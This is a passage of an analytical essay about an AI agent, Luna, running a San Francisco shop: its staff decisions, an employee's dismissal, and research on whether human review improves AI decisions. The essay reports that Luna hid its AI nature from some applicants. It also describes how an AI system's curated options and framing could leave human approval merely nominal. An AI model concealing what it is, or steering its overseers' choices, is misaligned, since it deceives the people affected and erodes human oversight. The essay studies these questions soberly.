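The staff work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay and gives them full legal protection. The company promised in its launch announcement that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", but added, "For now." Luna can choose whom to hire and when they work, but if the shop fails, Andon Labs still has to pay the staff what it owes them.

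Customers had more reason to notice how little authority the staff had. In June two visitors from Beth Israel Deaconess, a hospital in Boston, tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The Next Web reports that the employee could not take cash, card or electronic payment because nobody had authorised it. The visitors spent about two weeks sorting out the purchase by email, and the mugs arrived broken. In an ordinary shop the owner could have let the employee take the money, but Luna was unavailable and had not delegated the authority to accept payment.

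### The dismissal in August

*Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on 14 August that Luna had fired an employee. Andon Labs published its own account the same day and believes this was the first time an AI boss had fired a person.

Luna had written the rule that the worker broke. Six days before hiring staff, it wrote a handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days led to a formal warning, and further ones to dismissal. TechFeed, summarising a report by The Decoder, says the worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. On one of those shifts, the worker was alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals.

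Luna did not apply the rule because the handbook had, according to Andon Labs, "disappeared" from its memory. Better records would not have helped much, since even six late arrivals could have been enough for a warning. The worker had also caused problems besides the lateness and the snacks. Barmann says that when the worker announced another trip to a store, Luna replied "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

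Eventually someone at Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna first proposed a formal warning. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, a staff member then told Luna that the worker had already received warnings, and after more prompting Luna recommended dismissal.

Reports disagree about those warnings. The Next Web and Ynetnews say Luna spent months giving increasingly serious warnings and arranging extra training, while Huxiu says Luna never sent a formal warning. Perhaps Luna had complained to the worker informally, or someone at the company had given the formal warning. The handbook required a warning before dismissal, so if nobody had given one, Luna's first proposal was correct under its own rules, and the person who corrected it led it to the wrong answer.

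People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and accepted it. Luna suggested telling the worker in a conversation, so a human did that too, according to Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI* (2026). Luna then recommended a replacement who had missed a scheduled interview and may not have had the right experience.

In its announcement, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs called the dismissal "admittedly one where we had to remind her to act". But the company did more than remind Luna. It raised the question, directed Luna to the relevant rule and supplied the fact that apparently changed Luna's answer. The people with formal authority also controlled the information, so they probably had most of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

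The dismissal also conflicts with the company's stated policy on intervening. Petersson has said that people step in only if Luna decides something illegal or unethical, and keeping an unreliable employee is neither. As with the bottled water, the company intervened because Luna was managing badly.

### Was Luna too kind?

Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. Luna's delay could have come from a poor memory or from a reluctance to be strict, which would need different remedies. A firm could fix a poor memory by giving Luna the handbook at the start of every day. Once Luna had the rules in front of it, it did propose the next step, or at least what would have been the next step if nobody had warned the worker.

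Luna also seems to have been lenient when memory was not the problem. One employee wanted to work every day in May to save for a car, and Luna agreed. California generally entitles workers to one day of rest in every seven, and people at Andon Labs made Luna withdraw its approval. LobsterBlog quotes Luna's later explanation: "I was optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one."

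Huxiu reports that Luna and Mona, the agent that manages Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, approved all 26 leave requests they received. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the agents are more lenient than human managers, many of whom also approve most requests. A human manager who approves 95% of requests would have about a 26% chance of approving all 26. The graduation request is stronger evidence because granting it closed the shop, and even the employee had second thoughts.

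Andon Labs also tested other models on personnel decisions, including one test that used the untidy CV of the applicant who had missed an interview. In 21 simulated trials, about two-thirds of the models treated the untidiness as a sign of long experience, so Luna's choice of replacement may not have been peculiar to one system.

The models differed more when the interests of staff and business conflicted. LobsterBlog reports that GLM 5.2 sided with the employees in 63% of such scenarios, while GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business in 74%. If every scenario was decided for one side or the other, Sol favoured the business twice as often as GLM did. LobsterBlog points out that an owner can't tell from these figures which model is the better manager. A manager who always sides with the business would refuse leave even when granting it would not harm the business, and might lose good staff.

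These choices also affect who gets the shop's money. The owner pays for an employee's day of leave or higher wage, so her choice of model affects her profit, perhaps without her knowing it. She could state her own priorities in the instructions, but she would have to test whether the model followed them. Petersson expects models to become less lenient. "The models are increasingly being trained to be more ruthless and follow goals," he said.

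The staff disagree about what it is like to work for Luna. Ynetnews quotes employees who found having an algorithm as a boss "nauseating" and "disgusting". An employee who spoke to Pirate Wires said the job was the easiest he had ever had and described Luna as "a damn near non-entity". He worried more that the shop was not making money than about the dismissal of his colleague, whom he considered unreliable.

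### The café in Stockholm

Staff can correct an AI manager, as the baristas did at Mona's café. In the first week Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the baristas explained that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas began displaying Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

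The baristas had no right to overrule Mona, but they knew the oven was unsuitable for eggs. They had less reason to correct its mistakes about pay. Mona offered one candidate more than the candidate asked for, and agreed to raise some baristas' pay before they had started work. Generous pay may attract better staff, so these were not necessarily mistakes. But an extra $1 an hour for one full-time employee costs about $2,000 a year, far more than 120 eggs, and the employee is unlikely to report it as a mistake.

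Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* reports that Mona made 44,000 kronor in sales (between $4,000 and $5,000) and lost money on one event in return for exposure. A human manager might do the same to make a new café known. Whether the loss was sensible depends on how much money the owner is willing to lose while waiting for customers, which is the owner's decision rather than the manager's.

### Setting the claim against the decisions

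The table divides the San Francisco shop's decisions into Fama and Jensen's four steps. Some entries rely on Luna's own description of its board, and the last is inferred from who owns the shop and signed the lease.

| Decision | Proposed by | Approved by | Carried out by | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seek a profit | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Luna and staff | Andon Labs |
| Commit $100,000 and sign the lease | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs signed; Luna spends | Andon Labs |
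| Order ordinary stock and set prices | Luna | Luna | Luna and staff | Andon Labs, at times |
| Make large purchases | Luna | Andon Labs | Luna | Andon Labs |
| Choose new staff | Luna | Luna | Luna makes the offer; Andon Labs employs them | Andon Labs |
| Let an employee work all of May | The employee | Luna | Nobody, as Andon Labs intervened | Andon Labs |
| Dismiss an employee | Luna, after Andon Labs raised it | Andon Labs | A person | Andon Labs |
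| Close the shop for good | Nobody so far | Andon Labs | | |

Petersson's phrase fairly describes how Luna buys candles and sets their price. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found much the same division of work in April, with Luna handling stock, prices and suppliers while human attendants greeted customers and filled the shelves. But the phrase is wrong about the shop as a whole, because people made or would make all three of the big decisions and approved the dismissal.

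Luna chose the shop's brand and staff after little more than an instruction to open a shop and make money, so The Next Web overstates the human role when it says that every important decision so far followed a human prompt. Luna interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them a job after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It did not always tell them it was an AI unless they asked. These decisions mattered a good deal to the applicants, and Luna made them with much less help than it had with the dismissal.

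In its profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, Andon Labs advertises "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that such humans provide "a mirage". This is consistent with the table if it describes what the company wants to build. But the company's own shop currently relies on people for safety. Without them, an employee might have worked all of May without a day off, and only the AI would have judged whether a worker should lose their job.

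Andon Labs fills nearly all of the last column. It owns the shop, supervises its manager, chooses which conversations to publish and sells its expertise in testing AI. It deserves credit for being frank about the reminder, but an outside researcher with the full records could settle whether anyone warned the worker. The researcher could also check how often the board refuses Luna's requests, which would help show whether the board's approval is a real check.

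### Publicity or research?

Barmann thinks the humans led Luna to the dismissal. Corbeels (2026), in *AI-Informed Dismissal*, likewise argues that people shaped the decision and carried it out, and that the case reveals gaps in accountability. Barmann also sees "no clear purpose" for the shop except as a marketing tool for Andon Labs. The headline of a September report relayed by Slashdot describes a shop with no customers and nothing useful to buy.

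Andon Labs answers that relationships like the one between Luna and its staff may become very common, and that researchers should study dismissal because it is one of the most sensitive parts of such relationships. Barmann partly agrees. He calls the shop a stunt but thinks it could also be an early sign of what ordinary businesses will do.

Luna also replied to the critics in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, written 13 days after the opening. It conceded that some customers came because they were curious about AI, but argued that curiosity would not sustain a three-year lease and that the shop would fail quickly unless it was also good at ordinary business. By August the shop was losing money but still open, because Andon Labs could afford the losses and had its own reasons to continue.

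The shop can be both publicity and research, but the publicity makes its accounts harder to interpret. News coverage brings in customers whom an ordinary shop would have to pay to attract, so the sales may make Luna look like a better manager than it is. The publicity may also benefit Andon Labs in ways the shop's accounts don't record. If the company would otherwise have spent a hypothetical $50,000 on advertising, a shop that loses $40,000 could still save it money. A shopkeeper with no other business to advertise could not justify the loss this way.

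That difference matters more now that other businesses may use the system, which Andon Labs announced it was opening to them in September 2026, according to Slashdot. An outside owner who put an agent like Luna in charge would have to take on the company's responsibilities listed in the table, including the lease, the employment contracts and the final decision on dismissals. From July 2027, an owner in California would also have to follow the new rules on human review.

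A shopkeeper who bought the system to save time would probably find Andon Labs' checking the hardest part to replace. Andon Labs employs people to study what Luna does, and even they took weeks or months to act on an employee's lateness. The shopkeeper would have less reason to read the logs, and the AI might not tell her that an employee was late for three shifts out of four.

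## Does a human with the final say improve decisions?

Andon Labs' staff stopped Luna from letting an employee work a whole month without a day off, but they may also have persuaded it to dismiss an employee before its own rules allowed. Anyone who reviews a system's decisions can correct its mistakes but can also introduce new ones. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how often each happens, how serious the mistakes are and how long the review takes.

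In experiments, people who work with AI usually do better than people alone. But when the AI is better than the person at the task, giving the person the final say usually produces worse results than leaving the decision to the AI. Most of this evidence comes from small, repeated decisions, so it applies more to ordering stock than to closing a shop.

### Corrections and new mistakes

Suppose an AI manager makes 1,000 decisions a month and gets 100 of them wrong (the figures are invented). A reviewer corrects half of the wrong decisions but also makes 5% of the right ones wrong. She removes 50 mistakes and adds 45, which leaves 95. If the vendor improves the system so that it makes only 50 mistakes, the same reviewer removes 25 and adds about 48, which leaves about 73. She reviews as accurately as before, but the firm would now make fewer mistakes without her, 50 instead of 73.

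She could still save the firm money. If the mistakes she corrects are illegal rotas that cost $500 each, and those she adds are slightly worse prices that cost $50 each, she saves $12,500 and loses about $2,400. At three minutes per decision and $60 an hour, her time costs $3,000, so the firm gains about $7,100 a month. In general, review pays when

p · c · L > (1 − p) · s · l + t

where p is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, c is the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and L is the cost of each such mistake. On the other side, s is the share of right decisions that she spoils, l is the cost of spoiling one, and t is the cost of reviewing a decision. The firm would gain more if she reviewed only the rotas and left the prices alone.

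### Merchants and hiring managers who overruled software

Some of the best evidence on s and c comes from ordinary firms and predates today's AI models. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a car parts retailer whose software recommended which products to remove from which stores. The retailer's merchants could overrule it. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the software's recommendations in a random 15% of stores and the merchants' decisions in the rest.

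The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. This is probably because the software has little sales data for a new product, while a merchant may know that a car model is becoming popular and will soon need parts. The retailer could therefore have gained by letting merchants overrule the software only on new products.

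*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) found a similar pattern at 15 firms that hired for jobs resembling data entry or call centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but let managers hire whom they liked. An earlier version of the paper reports that new employees stayed about 15% longer once a firm had the test. But the managers who most often passed over a green applicant for a yellow one, or a yellow for a red, hired employees who left sooner.

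The study did not randomly assign which managers could overrule the test. Hoffman and colleagues also had no record of job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned the job down would appear to have overruled the test. Managers who did overrule it might also have chosen people who were better at the work but more likely to leave. But the researchers found no sign that overruling the test led to more productive employees at the firms that measured output per hour, which employed about a quarter of those hired.

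People sometimes improve a system's answer. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets) combined about 147,000 sales forecasts from six earlier studies and found that human adjustments typically improved the forecasts for just over half of the products. Lowering a forecast usually helped, especially if the change was large, while raising one was more likely to do harm. A shop owner might reasonably let her staff cut the AI's orders freely but ask them for a reason before they increase one.

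The point at which people contribute may also matter more than whether they have the final say. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later field experiment at a spare parts chain, in which merchants could change the sales forecast that an inventory algorithm used to work out what to stock. This raised profitability by 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the software. The experiment covered 24 merchants and 17,476 products. Only 521 of the products were in the growth stage, so the merchants were not just helping with new products.

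The two experiments do not prove that people should supply information and software should make the choice, because they differ in other ways, including which decision the merchants could influence. A trial to test this would need to let the same merchants change the forecast for some products and the final order for others.

### What hundreds of experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, the arrangement supporters of human control usually want.

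On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better.

Two tasks from one of these experiments show the difference. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI's advice |
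|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding when the AI is wrong. If this is right, an owner should not expect much from a reviewer who could not do the AI manager's job herself. Reviewers will probably also get worse if firms stop giving people the practice that builds judgment, as Klein worried.

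These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a new analysis limited to generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents found and read the studies, and the analysis will update automatically as new ones appear. It covers 420 papers so far.

People working with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on average than people working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But people working with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. On the same assumption, their average result beat only about 36% of the results the better one achieved alone.

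The second figure is less certain because it rests on 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. Most studies did not measure the AI alone, so they could not show whether the person was making things worse. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Because peer review takes time, few of the studies can have tested the models firms are using at the end of 2026. Better models probably make it harder for a reviewer to add anything, as in the example of the reviewer whose system improved.

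Dividing a task between a person and an AI seems to help, since combinations in the 2026 analysis did better when each handled different parts. This fits Simon's old advice to give each the work it is relatively better at. But the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways, and only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned the parts in advance, too few to settle the question.

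### AI interviewers and human recruiters

The largest recent trial in a working firm tested AI in one part of a manager's job, interviewing applicants. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with the recruitment company PSG Global Solutions on about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The company randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every group, a human recruiter then reviewed the interview and the applicant's test results and decided whether to offer a job.

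The recruiters offered jobs to 9.73% of the applicants assigned to the AI and 8.70% of those assigned to a person, although they had expected the AI to do worse. Applicants in the AI group were also 17% more likely to be hired and still employed a month later. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company after the study, but the company had no role in the analysis.

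The trial is good evidence that an AI can gather information for a human decision. It cannot show whether the human improved the decision, because humans made the final decision in every group. To test that, the company would have needed another group in which the AI also chose whom to hire.

The recruiters gave interview scores less weight when the AI had done the interview. Among applicants who came in person, a score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about 10 percentage points after a recruiter's interview but only about 7 after the AI's. After AI interviews, recruiters relied more on the language test. They may have been sensibly cautious about conversations they had not taken part in. But the AI's interviews drew out more of the information that predicts an offer, so the recruiters may have wasted some of it.

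eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* also reports that recruiters needed about twice as long to review the notes of an AI interview as those of a human one. Suppose a recruiter spends 20 minutes interviewing an applicant and five reviewing the notes. If the AI does the interview and the review takes ten minutes, she saves 15 minutes per applicant. But she can review only 48 applicants in an eight-hour day. If the AI interviews 100 a day, the backlog grows by 52 a day, and by the end of the week some of the best applicants may have taken other jobs. Jabarian and Henkel found that the AI did move the queue from arranging interviews to evaluating them.

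*Better Together* (2025) shows how researchers could test whether a person's choices improve on an AI's. Some recruiters saw only an applicant's CV and its score, while others also saw a report on an interview that an AI had conducted. The second group shortlisted people with weaker CVs but whom the AI had rated as more skilled. Hiring managers then interviewed the shortlisted applicants without knowing which group had picked them. A firm could add a third shortlist that the AI had picked alone, and see which list's candidates did best.

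Human review may be worth paying for even if it does not improve decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in hiring, describes two studies in which applicants rejected by an AI thought more highly of the organisation if a human manager had reviewed the rejection. In the Philippine trial, 78% of the applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer, but they knew that a person would make the decision. The law also requires some firms to provide human review.

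### Who should decide last?

Zhong (2025) models decisions that pass through several stages, some handled by people and others by technology. According to Ferreira and Li's summary, the best order depends on how many errors each stage corrects and how many it introduces, and the AI should typically decide last. As the first example in this section illustrates, nobody checks the answer after the last stage, so that stage should go to whoever changes the fewest right answers to wrong ones.

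A person who loses the final say may stop trying, so accuracy isn't the only consideration. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) add an AI to Aghion and Tirole's model of authority, in which an agent who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. The owner then has to weigh the AI's better choices against the human effort lost by giving it the final say.

Suppose a shop manager who has the final say talks to customers and has a 40% chance each year of finding an idea worth $20,000 (these figures are also invented). If the AI has the final say, she makes less effort and the chance falls to 10%. The AI's other decisions are worth $5,000 a year more than hers. If the manager has the final say, the owner can expect $8,000 a year from her ideas. If the AI has it, the owner can expect $2,000 from her ideas and $5,000 from better decisions, or $7,000 in total. The owner should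 therefore give the manager the final say, although the AI makes better decisions. If the AI's advantage grows to $7,000, the owner should give it to the AI instead.

The owner also doesn't have to let one of them decide everything. In *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, Dixon (2026) proposes mixing the AI's recommendation with one from a method the firm already trusts, and changing the AI's share as evidence about it builds up. Suppose the AI recommends spending $10,000 on Christmas stock and the usual method recommends $4,000. If the AI's share is a quarter, the shop spends $5,500. Dixon bases the share mainly on the AI's record and the risk involved, so the AI cannot gain influence just by expressing confidence.

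Dixon tested the idea only on artificial data and past financial markets. A simpler rule did better when the AI consistently performed poorly. Mixing also works only for decisions about amounts, such as how much stock to order, and not for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to dismiss an employee.

### When approval is nominal

All these comparisons assume that the reviewer can form her own view. Park explains how a reviewer can lose that ability while keeping the right to decide. An AI system may sort incoming problems and pass on only some of them, summarize long documents, and give plausible reasons for the action it recommends. Each of these saves a busy manager time, but together they can leave her approving a decision that the system has largely made.

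The failing shop described earlier shows what this could cost. The owner's AI manager offers her two plans. Carrying on as before has an expected value of minus $14,000, and carrying on with advertising has an expected value of minus $20,000.

She compares them carefully and chooses the first, which saves her $6,000. If the list had included closing the shop, worth $20,000, she could have been $34,000 better off. Without help, most owners would think of closing, but they might not think of subletting half the shop or selling the lease to a neighbour.

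The wording can influence her too. "A 30% chance of recovery" and "a 70% chance of losing everything you put in" describe the same prospects, but she may be more willing to keep the shop open after reading the first.

The owner can ask the system to argue for another option, but the vendor's training may keep it from changing its recommendation. By Park's measure, it takes at least three times as large a shift to change the favourite of a system that picks one option 99% of the time as it does for a system that picks it 90% of the time. The owner would do better to write down her own options before she reads the system's list, or to ask a system from a different vendor which options the list is missing.

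### What the board does not hear

A large company's board faces a similar problem because it learns about most decisions from the chief executive. In Ferreira and Li's model, a private AI adviser could weaken the board's control even if the directors never use AI.

In the model, a chief executive looks for deals and sometimes finds one she cannot assess. She can ask the board for help, but doing so reveals the limits of her ability, and a tough board will replace her. The owners choose how likely the board is to be tough. If it is too tough, she keeps quiet, and the company loses both the board's advice and the chance to find a better chief executive.

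This example uses the proportions from Ferreira and Li's charts, with invented dollar amounts. The chief executive values keeping her job at $480,000 and earns a $400,000 bonus if the deal succeeds. The board can solve her problem 60% of the time, so asking for help is worth $240,000 to her. She will ask if the chance of dismissal is at most 50%.

Now she gets an AI adviser that can solve the problem 20% of the time without anyone knowing she needed help. The board is still the better adviser, but asking the board gains her only 40% of the bonus, or $160,000. She will stay quiet unless the chance of dismissal falls to about 33%.

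The owners respond by choosing a friendlier board. Looking for deals then carries less risk of dismissal for the chief executive, so a smaller bonus is enough to make her look. But a smaller bonus also gives her less reason to ask for help, so the board has to become friendlier still. With these figures, the bonus ends up at about $333,000 and the chance of dismissal at 28%. The chief executive still tells the board about her problems only because the owners have made it safer to do so, and as a result the company keeps more weak chief executives.

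AI can still benefit the company if it makes the chief executive better at assessing deals. Giving the directors AI has limited benefits. If it improves their advice, she has more reason to ask for it, but it makes sense for the owners to appoint a tougher board only if AI improves the board's advice much more than it improves her alternatives to that advice. If AI only helps directors discover her problems on their own, nothing changes in the model, because she was already reporting them.

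Nobody appears to have tested these predictions on real boards. They also apply to a human chief executive who fears for her job. An AI manager with no job to protect might report every problem, but the owner would still depend on its summaries.

### Closing, investing and choosing aims

No published trial appears to have compared AI-run businesses whose owners could overrule the system with those whose owners could not. There is even less evidence on the three big decisions. The merchants decided what to stock, and the recruiters decided whom to hire. Hiring is a kind of continuation decision, but hiring a poor call centre worker costs a firm far less than keeping the wrong branch open.

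For a large decision, review costs much less relative to the money at stake. Suppose an AI recommends opening a new branch, and such recommendations are wrong 30% of the time, at an average cost of $40,000. The owner spends five hours, worth $500, reviewing each one. If she stops 40% of the bad branches, she saves an average of $4,800 per recommendation. If she also stops 20% of the good ones, which would have earned $20,000 each, she loses an average of $2,800. After subtracting the value of her time, her review gains $1,500 per recommendation. But if she stops only 25% of the bad branches and the same share of good ones, it loses $300. Whether her review is worthwhile depends almost entirely on how well she can tell good branches from bad, and none of the experiments measured that skill for decisions like this.

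An owner might keep a veto even if it cost her a little money on average, because she could lose all her savings on one bad branch. The experiments mostly compare average performance, so they provide little evidence about how well people prevent rare disasters.

Owners and AI systems also learn less from large decisions. A merchant who wrongly keeps a product can see the unsold stock within months, but an owner who closes a shop never finds out whether trade would have recovered. Researchers could test both owners and AI systems by giving them the accounts of real businesses from several years ago and asking which would survive. They would have to hide the businesses' names from the AI, because its training data might include the outcomes.

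The choice of aims is harder to test. Vaccaro and colleagues could include only experiments that measured performance, and the researchers running them had to decide beforehand what counted as good performance. A shop owner who chooses between earning another $6,000 and spending Sundays with her family is deciding for herself what counts as good. Researchers could test whether an AI predicts her choice, or whether she regrets it a year later, but they would need her answer to score the AI's.
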